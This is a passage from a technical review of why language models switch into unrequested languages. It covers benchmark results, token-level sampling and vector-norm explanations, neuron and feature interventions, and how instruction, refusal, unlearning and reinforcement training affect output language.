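| Qwen 3.7 Max | 89.0 | 86.9 | 84.9 | 4.1 |
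| Qwen 3.8 Max | 94.5 | 84.5 | 81.7 | 12.8 |

The seven high-resource languages include English, which raises that group's average because an agent already working in English can't fail by switching to it. If every English run passed, Claude Opus 4.8 would average about 88.8% on the other six, and leaving English out would shrink its drop from high- to low-resource languages from 3.7 points to 2.1. Gemini 3.1 Pro's drop would barely change. With or without English, the drop is large for three of the models. It is small for Claude Opus 4.8 and Qwen 3.7 Max, which both already fail about one run in ten in the high-resource group.

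The score also doesn't count language switches inside tool calls, which can slow an agent down without the user seeing why. In one Telugu shopping task, Qwen 3.8 Max began by searching a Telugu catalogue with English phrases and got no results. It eventually found the right four products by searching in Telugu, but it needed 201 tool calls, compared with 25 for the same task in English.

### Amharic, Hausa, Yoruba and Fongbe

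None of the 23 languages in *BabelArena* comes from sub-Saharan Africa. Onyame, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) included several in *CURE-MED*. They asked models open-ended medical questions in 13 languages and recorded how often the final answer was in the language of the question. The table gives that percentage for French and three African languages, and the average for all 13.

| Model | French | Hausa | Amharic | Yoruba | All 13 |
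|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 92.9 | 57.0 | 1.9 | 28.0 | 69.1 |
| GPT-5-mini | 98.6 | 43.0 | 24.8 | 32.3 | 75.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 67.9 | 35.4 | 12.4 | 23.7 | 48.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5.0 | 1.3 | 1.9 | 2.2 | 4.3 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 98.6 | 73.4 | 92.4 | 67.7 | 93.4 |

The prompt may partly explain these low rates. Onyame and colleagues trained their own models with a prompt that requires the final answer to be entirely in a named language but the reasoning to be mainly in English. They don't print the prompt they gave the commercial models. If they used the same one and checked the reasoning as well as the final answer, some responses may have failed because of English text that the prompt required.

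Gemini 2.5 Pro's scores almost certainly reflect a problem with the test. The model left Latin letters in only 0.5% of its translations, so it can probably answer in French. It also got only 23.6% of the French questions right, compared with 75.7% for the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash, so the problem affected more than the language of its answers. The answers may have been cut off before they finished.

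The results for GPT-5-mini are harder to dismiss. It answered 89.9% of the Hausa questions correctly, but only 43.0% of its answers were in Hausa. Even if every Hausa answer was correct, at least 46.8% of its answers were correct but in another language. The same calculation gives at least 24.7% for Yoruba and 17.1% for Amharic. Cut-off answers can't explain this, and a check that penalized requested English reasoning should also have lowered the French score of 98.6%. The judge may have had trouble recognizing Hausa, but it would have had to misjudge a great many answers to produce this result.

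Small open models did even worse. Qwen2.5-7B gave no answers in the right language in Amharic, Hausa, Swahili or Yoruba. After Onyame and colleagues trained it for the task, its rate of answering in the right language rose to between 64.8% and 77.4% in those four languages. Their largest model averaged 95.0% across all 13 languages.

In plain writing tasks, however, models mostly stayed in Hausa. For *Mining Large Language Models for Low-Resource Language Data* (2026), researchers had GPT-4o Mini and a Gemini model write texts in Hausa and in Fongbe, a language of Benin. GlotLID, a language identifier, labelled 100% of GPT-4o Mini's Hausa texts and 89% of Gemini's as Hausa. For Fongbe, the figures were 53% and 63%, and they varied widely by task. Gemini's ranged from 12% for dialogues to 100% for writing under set constraints. When GlotLID didn't label a text as Fongbe, it most often chose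 English, Yoruba or French. The English and French labels probably reflect real switches, but some of the Yoruba labels may be GlotLID's mistakes.

### Why the rates can't be compared directly

GPT-5-Chat put Chinese or Japanese characters into 0.57% of the sentences it translated, and Claude Opus 4.8 failed the language check on 38.2% of its planning runs. These rates are not directly comparable, because a planning run contains far more text than a sentence and fails if any passage is in the wrong language.

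The agent test may not be stricter than the translation test for a given piece of text. The judge in *BabelArena* is supposed to fail a run only for "meaningful prose" in the wrong language, so it might pass a run with a single Chinese character, which would fail a translation.

The tests also differ in how they tell the model which language to use. A translation prompt names the language. In the agent tasks, the model has to keep to the user's language while handling tool names and labels in English. The Language Confusion Benchmark includes both situations, and Command R scored 98.6% in one and 68.1% in the other.

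Studies define "low-resource language" differently. Onyame and colleagues count Hindi as low-resource and Vietnamese as high-resource, based on how accurately one Qwen model answered medical questions in each. *BabelArena* puts both in its middle group. A ten-point drop from high- to low-resource languages in one study therefore can't be compared with a ten-point drop in the other.

Comparing scores directly could be misleading, as the results for Hausa show. GPT-4o Mini scored 100% and the newer GPT-5-mini scored 43.0%, but GPT-4o Mini was writing texts, GPT-5-mini was answering medical questions, and different software checked the results. No one has run both models on both tasks, so we can't tell how much of the gap comes from the models.

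Small changes to a prompt can matter as much as the choice of model. When Marwah and colleagues added an irrelevant Hindi sentence to prompts, Llama-3.1-8B answered in Hindi script, while Phi-3, Mistral-7B and Qwen-2.5 more often declined to answer. All five models in the study were stable on multiple-choice questions. Testing only clean prompts or only multiple-choice questions would not have revealed Llama's switch to Hindi script.

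Comparisons within a study are safer, since all the models get the same prompts and the same check. All five models in *BabelArena* switched language more often when working in low-resource languages, which is fairly good evidence that agents in general do so. Evidence that any one company's models are the most consistent is weak, since Claude Sonnet 4 had the cleanest translations in 2025 but Claude Opus 4.8 came fourth out of five on planning a year later.

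### Newer models and real use

A search in early December 2026 found no published rates of unrequested language switching for GPT-6, Claude Opus 5.5 or Gemini 4. The search did not cover the system cards that companies release with new models, which may include them. The scores of earlier models are a poor guide, given how much Llama changed in a single release.

Figures from real use are also scarce. One comes from *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025), a report on complaints about OpenAI's coding agent, Codex. Users had seen it change language in the middle of an answer. The Codex team traced these reports to a bug in the software that restricts which tokens the model may choose, and estimated that the bug had affected less than 0.25% of sessions. This is not a general rate of language confusion, because it leaves out switches with other causes and may include sessions that had no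 switch.

The report includes an example of the problems a rare switch can cause. Codex explained in English what a piece of code was for and said that nothing important depended on it. It then switched to Korean to explain what to change if the user removed it.

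## What happens inside a model when it switches?

Every unrequested switch starts with one token in the wrong language. Either the model gave that token the highest score, or a token in the right language scored higher and the random draw picked the wrong one. Lowering the temperature makes the second kind of switch less likely but the first kind more likely. Researchers disagree about how many switches come from the random draw, and they have several explanations for why a wrong-language token would score highest.

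### From scores to a token

At each position, the model's layers turn the text so far into a list of numbers called the hidden state, which has 4,096 numbers in Qwen3-8B. The model takes the dot product of the hidden state and a stored vector for each token in the vocabulary to get that token's score, or logit. It then chooses a token from the logits using softmax, nucleus sampling and a random draw.

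In a toy example from Marchisio and colleagues, the Chinese word for "fox" ranks fourth by score among five candidates to follow "the quick brown". The table shows how raising the temperature affects that word when nucleus sampling keeps 75% of the probability.

| Temperature | Tokens kept | Chance of the Chinese word |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | fox | 0% |
| 0.5 | fox, dog, cube | 0% |
| 0.8 | fox, dog, cube | 0% |
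| 0.9 | fox, dog, cube, Chinese word | 15.3% |
| 1.0 | fox, dog, cube, Chinese word | 16.2% |
| 2.0 | fox, dog, cube, Chinese word | 20.5% |

The three English words together hold more than 75% of the probability until the temperature reaches about 0.87. Above that they hold slightly less, so the Chinese word enters the nucleus and its chance of being picked jumps from zero to 15%. Raising the temperature further adds little to that chance. A caption in the paper has the effect backwards, but the numbers beside it agree with these. At a temperature of 1, the English words hold 73.1%, so shrinking the nucleus to 70% would also exclude the Chinese word.

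All of this depends on "fox" having the top score. If "fox" and the Chinese word swapped scores, a higher temperature would make the right language more likely. At a temperature of 0.3, the Chinese word would be the only candidate, so the model would be certain to write it. At a temperature of 1, its chance would be 41.8%, and the three English words would share the other 58.2%.

### Nine confusion points

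Marchisio and colleagues proposed that real switches happen where the probabilities are spread over many tokens, as in the higher-temperature rows of the table. To check, they had Command R answer 15 Chinese prompts at a temperature of 0.7 and looked for stray English. They found it in five answers, with nine confusion points among 1,500 token positions.

At each position they counted the tokens in the nucleus and calculated the Shannon entropy of the probabilities:

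H = − Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

The entropy of a model's next-token distribution is 0 when one token is certain, and it grows as the probability spreads out. It describes a single choice of token, unlike Language Confusion Entropy, which describes the mix of languages in a finished text.

| | Nine confusion points | Other 1,491 positions |
|---|---|---|
| Mean entropy | 1.228 | 0.356 |
| Mean number of tokens in the nucleus | 3.56 | 1.61 |

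The paper doesn't state the unit of entropy. The confusion points were about as uncertain as an even choice among 2.3 tokens if the unit is bits, or 3.4 if it is natural units. Either way, the next token was nearly certain at the other positions. When Command R put the English word "called" into a Chinese answer, the word was only the third most likely option, with a 22.1% chance. The five answers with stray English were no more uncertain overall than the other ten, so the uncertainty was confined to particular spots.

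Nine points from five answers are weak evidence, especially as they cover one model and one direction of switching. The nine nuclei held 32 tokens in total, but the paper doesn't report how many each held. If one held 16, the other eight would average only two. Three of the points were also the start of line-level confusion, which may not have the same cause as a stray word.

The comparison also has a built-in bias. A model can sample something other than its top token only if the nucleus holds at least two tokens. The nucleus averaged 1.61 tokens at the other positions, so at least 39% of those positions must have had only one. Any draw other than the top token would therefore tend to come from a larger nucleus than average, whether it produced English or a slightly odd Chinese word. A fairer test would compare the confusion points with positions where Command R sampled a Chinese token that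 was not its top token. It would also help to know how many equally uncertain positions passed without a switch.

*Do LLM hallucination detectors suffer from low-resource effect?* (2026) offers some indirect support for the idea. It reports substantially higher next-token entropy in low-resource languages than in high-resource ones. Models split low-resource text into more tokens, and each of those tokens appears less often in training, so no single candidate stands out. That might help explain why the agents in *BabelArena* switched more often in low-resource languages, though the entropy study didn't measure switching. Marchisio and colleagues similarly suspected that a model can choose an English token when tokens in the right language were too rare in training for any of them to score highly.

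### When the wrong token has the top score

A year later, Zhang and colleagues looked at Qwen3-8B's candidate tokens on their translation test. The wrong-language token was the top candidate at 56.74% of confusion points. A token in the right language was among the top three 99.29% of the time.

The paper doesn't give the number of points examined, but both percentages fit a total of 141, where the top-ranked token was in the wrong language at 80 points and at least one of the top three was in the right language at 140. If the total was 141, the true share of points with a wrong-language token ranked first could be from about half to 65%.

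They also define a confusion point more loosely than Marchisio and colleagues, counting any position where a token in a different language from the previous one appears among the candidates, even if the model doesn't write it. Their count could therefore include positions where a wrong-language token ranked third, with a small probability, and the model wrote the right word. Because models pick their top choice more often than their third, the wrong-language token was probably the top choice in more than 56.74% of the switches that appeared in the output.

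This suggests that random sampling isn't the main cause. A model that always takes its top choice would still write the wrong-language token at more than half of these points. When the researchers tried this with Qwen3-8B, the share of its translations with stray Chinese or Japanese characters only fell from 4.5% to 4.2%. The agents in *BabelArena* also switched languages at temperature 0.

The two studies don't directly contradict each other, since they used different models and tasks. Entropy can also be high when the most likely token is in the wrong language. Suppose four Chinese synonyms would each fit the next position with a probability of 17.5%, and one English word has 30%. The choice is uncertain and Chinese has 70% of the total probability, but the most likely token is English. Always taking the most likely token would cause a switch, whereas sampling according to the probabilities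 would avoid it 70% of the time.

The 99.29% figure shows that the model rarely lacked a candidate token in the right language, so a filter that removes wrong-language tokens would nearly always leave a sensible one to choose. The Language Confusion Gate works this way, but filtering doesn't explain why the wrong token scored so highly.

### Longer vectors for some languages

Zhang and colleagues trace part of the problem to the last multiplication. If h is the hidden state and eᵢ is the stored vector for token i, then:

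logitᵢ = h · eᵢ = ‖h‖ × ‖eᵢ‖ × cos(h, eᵢ)

The double bars stand for a vector's length, or norm. The cosine measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction, from −1 for opposite to 1 for identical. At a given position, the hidden state h is the same for every candidate token, so ‖h‖ can't change the tokens' ranking, which depends on the length of each token's vector and its cosine with h.

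Take a hidden state of length 10 and an Arabic token with a vector of length 1.0 and a cosine of 0.30. Its logit is 3.0. A Chinese token with a cosine of 0.27 points in a slightly worse direction, but if its vector has a length of 1.2, its logit is 3.24 and it wins. Dividing each logit by the token's length gives 3.0 for the Arabic token and 2.7 for the Chinese one, which restores the better match. (These numbers are invented for illustration.)

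To see whether some languages have longer vectors, the researchers took the longest 5% of vectors in each model's vocabulary and calculated what share of each group of tokens was among them. If length were unrelated to language, every figure below would be about 5%.

| Model | Latin script (%) | Chinese and Japanese (%) | Other scripts (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 4.61 | 10.74 | 0.14 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 5.50 | 6.52 | 0.07 |
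| Llama3.1-8B | 5.95 | 4.38 | 1.34 |
| Gemma3-12B | 5.04 | 0.94 | 2.40 |
| GPT-OSS | 7.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The last column, which the paper labels "low-resource", covers every other script, including Russian and Arabic. Tokens in this column are rare among the longest vectors in all five models. At one confusion point in Qwen3-8B, dividing the logits by vector length removed the wrong-language tokens from the top ten. The researchers don't report how often this happens, but they find that a gate trained on length-adjusted logits generally prevents more errors than one trained on raw logits, which suggests that vector length contributes to the errors.

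Vector length can't explain every switch. Zhang and colleagues point out that Chinese and English tokens both tend to have long vectors, so length doesn't explain switches between those two languages. It also doesn't explain switches between two languages with short vectors. If Claude's vectors follow the same pattern, length should also reduce the chance of a switch from English into Russian, like the one in the early version of Claude Opus 4.6.

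The researchers' own error rates only partly track vector length. Among four models they tested on translation, Qwen3-8B has the largest share of long Chinese and Japanese vectors and made the most errors in those scripts (4.5% of translations), while Gemma3-12B has the smallest share and made the fewest (0.2%). Between these two, however, Llama3.1-8B has a smaller share than Qwen3-30B-A3B but made three times as many errors. GPT-OSS, an open OpenAI model, has no Chinese or Japanese tokens among its longest vectors, yet it put such characters into 0.38% of its answers to coding problems in Arabic and Hebrew. Besides vector length, something must also be pointing the hidden state in the wrong direction.

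### The last layers

*Mechanistic Understanding and Mitigation of Language Confusion in English-Centric Large Language Models* (Nie, Schmid and Schütze, 2025) examines where the hidden state goes wrong in Llama3-8B, which often answers in English when it shouldn't.

They first tested how much a single token matters. Whenever Llama3-8B switched, they replaced the first wrong-language token with the one chosen by a version of the model that had extra multilingual training, then let Llama3-8B continue. Its line-level pass rate on the monolingual part of the Language Confusion Benchmark rose from 36.5% to 68.9%, so replacing one token fixed about half of the failed answers. The version with extra multilingual training scored 96.8%, so in many of the other cases Llama3-8B presumably went back to English later.

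Assuming that answers had similar numbers of lines, only about 5% of lines in the original model's failed answers were in the right language. Most of these failures were therefore probably answers written almost entirely in English, which is a different problem from one Chinese word in an Arabic translation. The replaced token must often have been at or near the beginning of the answer.

The researchers then used TunedLens, a tool that converts the hidden state after each layer into provisional guesses at the next token. Just before a confusion point or a correct token, they counted how many of the top ten guesses at every layer were in English and how many were in the target language. They did this for Arabic, Chinese, Portuguese and Turkish.

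In the early and middle layers, English tokens dominated whether or not the model was about to switch languages. In the last few layers, target-language tokens rose steeply and overtook English when the answer stayed in the right language, but lagged behind when the model was about to switch. In slides for a talk on *Mechanistic Understanding and Mitigation of Language Confusion in English-centric LLMs*, Nie (2025) calls this a late-stage failure rather than a gradual drift.

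English was bound to lead in the last layer before a switch, because the model was about to write English. The useful finding is how late the two groups separate, which agrees with other work on how models handle several languages. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026), a review, describes early layers that are specific to the input language, middle layers with a shared representation, and final layers that convert that representation into the output language. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026), a survey, cites a study that attributes a model's factual inconsistencies between languages to the same late transition.

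The review describes the middle layers as independent of any language and says this isn't just a product of English-heavy training, whereas Nie and colleagues found that the middle layers of Llama3-8B looked English. Part of the difference may come from the tool. TunedLens expresses every hidden state as words, so an abstract idea may come out as an English word simply because English words are common.

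### Switching off 100 neurons

Next, Nie and colleagues looked for the parts of the model responsible. Each layer of Llama3-8B has 14,336 neurons in its feed-forward network, the part that processes each position separately. Each neuron adds its own small vector to the hidden state. The researchers scored a neuron v by how much it raised the log probability of the token w that the model went on to write:

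Importance(v) = log p(w | h + A + v) − log p(w | h + A)

Here h is the hidden state from the previous layer and A is what the layer's attention mechanism adds to it. At confusion points, the most important neurons were concentrated in the last layers.

They then chose 100 neurons per language, set their activity to zero, and measured the share of lines in the right language, averaged over 14 languages. Choosing the neurons that most often ranked as important left the share at about 36%. Choosing those with the highest total importance raised it to 67%. The best method was to compare the original model with the multilingual version and choose the neurons whose importance had fallen most, which raised the share to 78%.

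The first method's failure is a warning that a neuron can rank as important at nearly every confusion point without causing the switch. It may be doing something the model needs for any text.

The benefit varied a lot by language:

| Language | Original (%) | 100 neurons off (%) | Multilingual training (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Portuguese | 74.3 | 97.1 | 99.8 |
| Italian | 39.8 | 95.3 | 100.0 |
| Chinese | 24.0 | 89.4 | 93.8 |
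| Arabic | 33.4 | 85.5 | 98.7 |
| Turkish | 37.6 | 57.3 | 96.9 |
| Japanese | 17.4 | 50.0 | 95.8 |
| Korean | 23.5 | 40.3 | 100.0 |

The edit came within ten percentage points of multilingual training in only four of the 14 languages, so Nie and colleagues are generous in describing the two as on par for most languages. Still, changing so few neurons had a large effect, and neurons chosen on one set of prompts also worked on another. On average, the edit did little harm to accuracy, which fell from 46.4% to 44.9% on a test of logical inference and from 98.4% to 98.2% on a test of sentiment. But inference accuracy in Vietnamese dropped from 46% to 37%.

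This is stronger evidence than the layer analysis, because the researchers intervened and the output changed. But they don't report how the edited model performs in English. If it also got worse at answering English prompts in English, the neurons would simply be ones that produce English, and turning them off would push the model towards other languages whatever caused the original error.

An English default also doesn't explain some switches. When Oh and colleagues gave models prompts that mixed Korean and English, Chinese and Cyrillic text appeared in some answers. Mid-answer switches of this kind were most common in Qwen 2.5, one of the more multilingual models they tested.

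### Features for a language

Researchers at Alibaba studied switches into Chinese using sparse autoencoders, networks that learn to rebuild a hidden state by combining a few directions, called features, from a large dictionary. For Qwen3-8B, the dictionary in *Qwen-Scope* has about 64,000 features, of which at most 50 or 100 are used at once.

Some features respond almost only to one language. To find them, the researchers took each feature's average activity on text in that language and subtracted its average activity on text in other languages. The features with the largest difference are the most specific to that language.

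*Qwen-Scope* describes a case in which a Qwen3 model mixed Chinese into its answer to an English prompt while a Chinese-language feature was highly active. When the researchers suppressed that feature, the model answered only in English.

A single repaired answer could be luck, but there is a larger experiment behind it. Deng, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *SASFT*, collected answers from five Gemma, Llama and Qwen models that switched into Chinese when they shouldn't have. On average, the Chinese feature rose over the tokens before the switch. The researchers then went to the token just before the first Chinese one and subtracted the feature from the hidden state in the last layer:

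x′ = x − λd

Here x is the hidden state, d is the direction of the Chinese feature, and λ sets how much of the feature to remove. Removing more of it prevented more switches. Removing an English feature made little difference, so the effect didn't come just from disturbing the model. *Qwen-Scope* presents the same experiment, so the two papers don't independently confirm each other.

The subtraction had to be large to work well. Deng and colleagues think this is because language features are also present in earlier layers, which a change to the last layer doesn't affect. They also found that training models to strengthen the right language's feature reduced switching less than training them to weaken the wrong language's feature. This suggests that, at least in these models, switching is due more to an overly strong feature for the wrong language than to a weak one for the right language.

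The rise before a switch is compatible with Nie's remark that confusion is not a gradual drift. Deng and colleagues followed a feature from one token to the next, while Nie followed one position through the layers of the model. Pressure towards Chinese could build up over several tokens, with the last layers still determining the output language at each one.

A monitor could use this rise as an early warning of a switch, but we can't tell how many false alarms it would raise. The average covers only answers in which a switch followed, so we don't know how often the Chinese feature rises and then falls again harmlessly.

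### Which explanations compete?

Findings conflict mainly over how much sampling contributes to switching. If most switches came from sampling a lower-scoring token, a low temperature would nearly eliminate them, but the results for Qwen3-8B show that it doesn't. Sampling still matters when the right token scores only slightly higher than the others, as may have happened at many of Command R's nine confusion points. For the models and tasks studied since, scores that favor the wrong language seem to be the larger problem.

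The explanations for bad scores are mostly compatible because they concern different parts of the same formula. The late-layer neurons and the language features change the direction of the hidden state, while vector length gives some tokens an advantage regardless of that direction. A slightly overactive Chinese feature may therefore cause no switch unless a Chinese token also has a vector long enough to give it the highest score.

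The explanations differ on how much each cause contributes. If vector length were the main cause, dividing by it would repair most confusion points. If the hidden state already pointed towards Chinese, the division would change little, and only suppressing the feature would help. None of these papers compares the two repairs on the same switches, but someone could, because both teams at Alibaba worked with versions of Qwen3-8B. The test would be to try each repair on the same few hundred switches and count how many it prevents.

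Language switching may also have no single explanation. The English default in Llama3-8B plausibly causes whole answers in English, and the Chinese feature plausibly causes stray Chinese words, but these could be separate problems. Llama3.1-8B, the next release at the same size, wrote 98.8% of its lines in the right language on the same prompts, so its training must have changed whatever made the earlier model fall back on English.

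## How does training make models switch language?

Developers first train a chat model on a huge collection of text, which produces a base model that can only continue a passage. They then train it to follow instructions, refuse dangerous requests or work through hard problems, and any of these later stages can change which language it writes in. This is usually a side effect. The training examples may all be in one language, or answers may be scored only on whether they are safe or correct, so switching isn't penalized.

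### Instruction tuning

Instruction tuning trains a base model on requests paired with good answers. Marchisio and colleagues compared four models before and after this stage, using prompts in Arabic, Chinese, Hindi, Japanese, Korean and Vietnamese. The table gives average line-level pass rates in percent.

| Model | Base model | After tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | 98.5 | 6.0 |
| Llama 3 70B | 94.7 | 12.1 |
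| Command R | 85.9 | 99.6 |
| Command R+ | 78.4 | 99.2 |

Llama 2 answered every Korean prompt in Korean before tuning and none afterwards. Tuning made Meta's models almost stop answering in the right language, while Cohere's models did so almost every time after tuning, so the effect must depend on how each company tuned its models. Marchisio and colleagues suspected that Meta's tuning examples were mostly in English.

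Base models often don't answer the question, but they can still pass the line check. Korean text usually follows Korean text, so a model that only continues a Korean prompt passes. Llama 2's 98.5% shows that it could write in these languages before tuning, but it may still have been useless as a chatbot in them.

To test their suspicion, the researchers tuned the Command R base model themselves. They trained one version only on English examples and another on a mixture that was 90% English, with most of the other 10% machine-translated. They also applied preference tuning, which teaches a model to favor the better of two answers. The preference data was all English in one case and half multilingual in the other.

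| Version of Command R | Monolingual LPR | Monolingual WPR | Cross-lingual LPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 86.2 | 98.7 | 1.1 |
| English-only tuning | 77.8 | 96.2 | 78.3 |
| English-only tuning and preferences | 74.3 | 90.9 | 85.7 |
| Tuning with 10% multilingual data | 98.3 | 95.5 | 78.2 |
| Multilingual tuning and preferences | 98.9 | 93.4 | 89.4 |

The monolingual line-level figures cover all 15 benchmark languages, which is why the base model has 86.2% here and 85.9% in the first table. English-only tuning lowered its score by 8.4 points, while tuning on the mixture with 10% multilingual data raised it to 98.3%. Both tuned versions started from the same base model, so this is good evidence that English-only examples cause language confusion.

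The experiment doesn't reproduce the scale of Llama 2's collapse, though. Averaged over 15 languages, Command R still passed on 74.3% of prompts after both rounds of English-only training, while the tuned Llama 2 passed on only 48.3%. Llama 2's average also understates how badly it did in other languages, because it kept answering in Spanish and French. The gap between the models may exist because Meta tuned Llama 2 for longer, or because Llama 2 had seen less non-English text to begin with.

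English-only tuning improved results on the cross-lingual prompts, which ask in English for a reply in another language. The base model passed on 1.1% of them, and both tuned versions passed on about 78%. The base model had not been trained to follow instructions, and English examples were enough to teach it to do so. The same training can therefore make a model better at obeying "Reply in French" but worse at answering a French question in French.

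Training on multilingual examples fixed whole lines in the wrong language but not stray words. The word-level pass rate was 98.7% for the base model and 93.4% after multilingual tuning and preference tuning. Preference tuning lowered this rate whether the training data was multilingual or all English, but the drop was larger with all-English data.

### Prompts in one language, answers in another

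Tuning data can also push a model away from English. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues blamed this behavior in an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 on training examples that paired prompts translated into English with answers left in the original language. A model trained on such data can predict the answer's language only from traces of the original language in the translated prompt, such as topic or phrasing.

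The researchers reached this explanation using a natural language autoencoder, a pair of language models in which one turns a hidden state into a written description and the other tries to rebuild the hidden state from the description alone. They applied it to five conversations in which Claude had switched to Russian, Chinese, Korean, Arabic and Spanish. In each one, the descriptions mentioned the language of the coming answer well before Claude wrote any of it, and hardly mentioned other foreign languages. In the conversation about vodka, they mentioned Russian before the word "vodka" appeared.

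This made the researchers suspect the training data, and they later found examples with the mismatch. Those examples are stronger evidence than the descriptions, which often contain false details. *Natural language autoencoders*, Anthropic's shorter account of the same research, says that the data caused the switching, but the case study says only that the data corroborated the hypothesis. Retraining the model without those examples would test the hypothesis directly, but the case study doesn't describe such a test.

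### Refusal training

Safety training often teaches a model to refuse harmful requests. Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani (2026), in *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models*, tested how this affects the language the model answers in. They built RefusEU, a dataset of harmful requests in English, German, Italian, French, Spanish, Portuguese, Polish, Czech, Slovak, Slovenian, Lithuanian and Latvian. Each request comes with a refusal and a harmful answer. They took two Llama models (8 billion and 70 billion parameters) whose tendency to refuse had been removed, and trained them to refuse again.

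Their method, direct preference optimization, minimizes this loss for a request x with a refusal c and a harmful answer h:

loss = −log σ( β [ log(p(c|x) / p₀(c|x)) − log(p(h|x) / p₀(h|x)) ] )

Here p is the probability that the model being trained gives an answer, p₀ is the probability that the starting model gave it, σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β is a constant set to 0.1. The loss falls as the refusal becomes more likely relative to the harmful answer. The researchers had filtered out answers in the wrong language, so no pair compared a Slovak refusal with an English one. The training therefore could not directly teach the model that refusing a Slovak request in English was a mistake.

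The experiment compared four training sets: English only (2,889 examples), the six high-resource languages (17,334), all 12 languages (34,668), and all except English (31,779). The table shows the percentage of the 8B model's answers that were in the language of the request, for eight of the languages.

| Language | Before training | English only | High-resource | All 12 | All but English |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
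| Spanish | 99.9 | 99.9 | 99.9 | 99.1 | 98.4 |
| French | 97.9 | 95.1 | 97.4 | 22.3 | 77.0 |
| German | 88.1 | 44.6 | 58.1 | 56.9 | 28.6 |
| Polish | 91.1 | 75.9 | 86.4 | 79.6 | 82.9 |
| Czech | 82.1 | 40.8 | 90.4 | 82.4 | 80.9 |
| Slovak | 73.8 | 23.4 | 56.1 | 62.5 | 66.6 |
| Slovenian | 87.1 | 43.7 | 71.8 | 42.3 | 70.0 |
| Latvian | 82.4 | 53.2 | 44.1 | 65.7 | 34.5 |

English-only training lowered the figures for German, Czech, Slovak and Slovenian by 41 to 50 points. All the test prompts were harmful requests, so these figures mostly describe refusals rather than ordinary answers. After this training, the model gave a harmful answer to only 3.6% of Slovak requests, so it had presumably learned to refuse them, but in a language other than Slovak.

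Multilingual training data didn't prevent language switching, contrary to what Marchisio and colleagues' experiment would suggest. Averaged over all 12 languages, the model answered in the right language 68.2% of the time after English-only training and 68.5% after training on all 12. It answered French requests in French far less often when the training included French. In separate runs on single languages, the model answered German requests in German only 17.0% of the time after training on German alone, but 67.9% after training on Italian alone. The idea that a model loses the languages missing from its training data can't explain these results.

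The amount of training may matter. The 12-language set was 12 times as large as the English one, so the model had many more updates in which to drift. Nobody compared sets with equal numbers of examples, which would separate the effect of more training from the effect of more languages.

A multiple-choice test can't detect when training makes a model answer in the wrong language. Krasnodębska and colleagues conclude that multilingual training can improve safety without harming general performance, which they measured with a multiple-choice test of knowledge. The 8B model scored 55.5% on the French version before training and 55.4% after training on all 12 languages, but after that training it answered French requests in French only 22.3% of the time.

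The 70B model barely changed after English-only training, still answering in the language of the request at least 99.4% of the time in every language. Its worst result in any of the four conditions was 86.1%, for Italian after training on all 12 languages. Size may not be the only reason the two models differed. The 8B model was already inconsistent before the refusal training. It answered Slovak requests in Slovak 73.8% of the time, compared with 99.9% for the ordinary version of the model that still refused. The 70B model started at nearly 100% in every language.

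The researchers also tested finished models, including OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. It was the safest of them, giving harmful answers to at most 1.9% of requests in any language. But it nearly always refused in English, with the sentence "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that." It answered in the user's language on 23.6% of Czech requests and 0.95% of German ones. English-only refusal training could produce this pattern, but the researchers didn't examine how OpenAI trained the model. The ordinary Llama 3.1 models stayed in the user's language more than 98% of the time, so a model can refuse without switching to English.

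### Unlearning in English only

Developers sometimes want a model to forget something, such as a person's private details. Unlearning trains a finished model to stop giving that information. One common method, gradient ascent, minimizes:

loss = α × average of log p(a|q)

Here *q* is a question, *a* is the answer that the model should forget, and *α* sets the strength of the training. The loss falls as the model becomes less likely to write *a*. If *a* is an English sentence, the loss does not include the probability of a Chinese sentence with the same meaning.

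Suppose someone asks about a person's education, and the model gives "university" a probability of 90%, the Chinese word for university 6%, and other English words 4%. (These numbers are invented.) If unlearning lowers "university" to 1% and the other options grow in proportion, the Chinese word rises to 59%. The training has reduced the loss, but the model still reveals the fact in Chinese.

Hwang, Kim and colleagues (2025) proposed this explanation in *Uncovering the Potential Risks in Unlearning* after observing language switching in an experiment. They invented 40 people with seven personal facts each and wrote questions and answers about them in English, German, Chinese, Russian and Korean. They trained Llama 2 7B and Qwen2 7B until both answered the questions almost perfectly, then trained them to unlearn some of the facts in English only.

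Afterwards, Qwen2 answered almost everything in Chinese. The researchers split each answer into fragments of three to six words and calculated the share that were in a different language from the question. This share was 100% for English, German and Russian questions and 95.7% for Korean ones. For Llama 2, which knows other languages less well, it stayed below 1%.

The switch also made the usual unlearning score misleading, because that score compares each answer with a reference in the language of the question. Qwen2 scored 0% on English questions about the unlearned facts, which suggests complete forgetting, but 43% of its answers still contained the fact when ChatGPT compared them by meaning. The scores are consistent with a test of only 14 questions per language, so 43% is probably six answers. Qwen2 also scored 0% on the English questions about facts it was supposed to keep, although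 90% of those answers were correct in meaning.

Two other experiments support the explanation. When the models had first learned the facts only in English, unlearning them in English caused almost no switching, presumably because Qwen2 had no memorized Chinese answer to give instead. When the researchers unlearned the facts in all five languages, the share of wrong-language fragments in Qwen2's answers averaged 0.4%.

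The explanation fits Llama 3.1 8B better than Qwen2. After English-only unlearning, Llama 3.1 tended to answer English questions in Spanish, but mostly answered German, Hindi, Spanish and Thai questions in the right language. Qwen2 also switched to Chinese on German, Korean and Russian questions, even though the training had penalized only English wording. The researchers suggest that Chinese was the closest language to English inside Qwen2, and Spanish inside Llama 3.1. That might determine which language a model switches to from English, but it doesn't explain why Qwen2 switched to Chinese on German questions.

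In practice, developers may not know which languages a model has learned a fact in. The experiment was also small, and it was artificial because the models had memorized matching answers in five languages just beforehand. We don't know whether facts that a model learns from ordinary text would cause the same switch.

### Rewarding only correct answers

Reinforcement learning has a model attempt each problem many times and makes the successful attempts more likely. In maths a program can check the final answer, so nobody has to grade the reasoning. A widely used method, Group Relative Policy Optimization, gives each attempt i an advantage:

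Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean reward) / standard deviation of rewards

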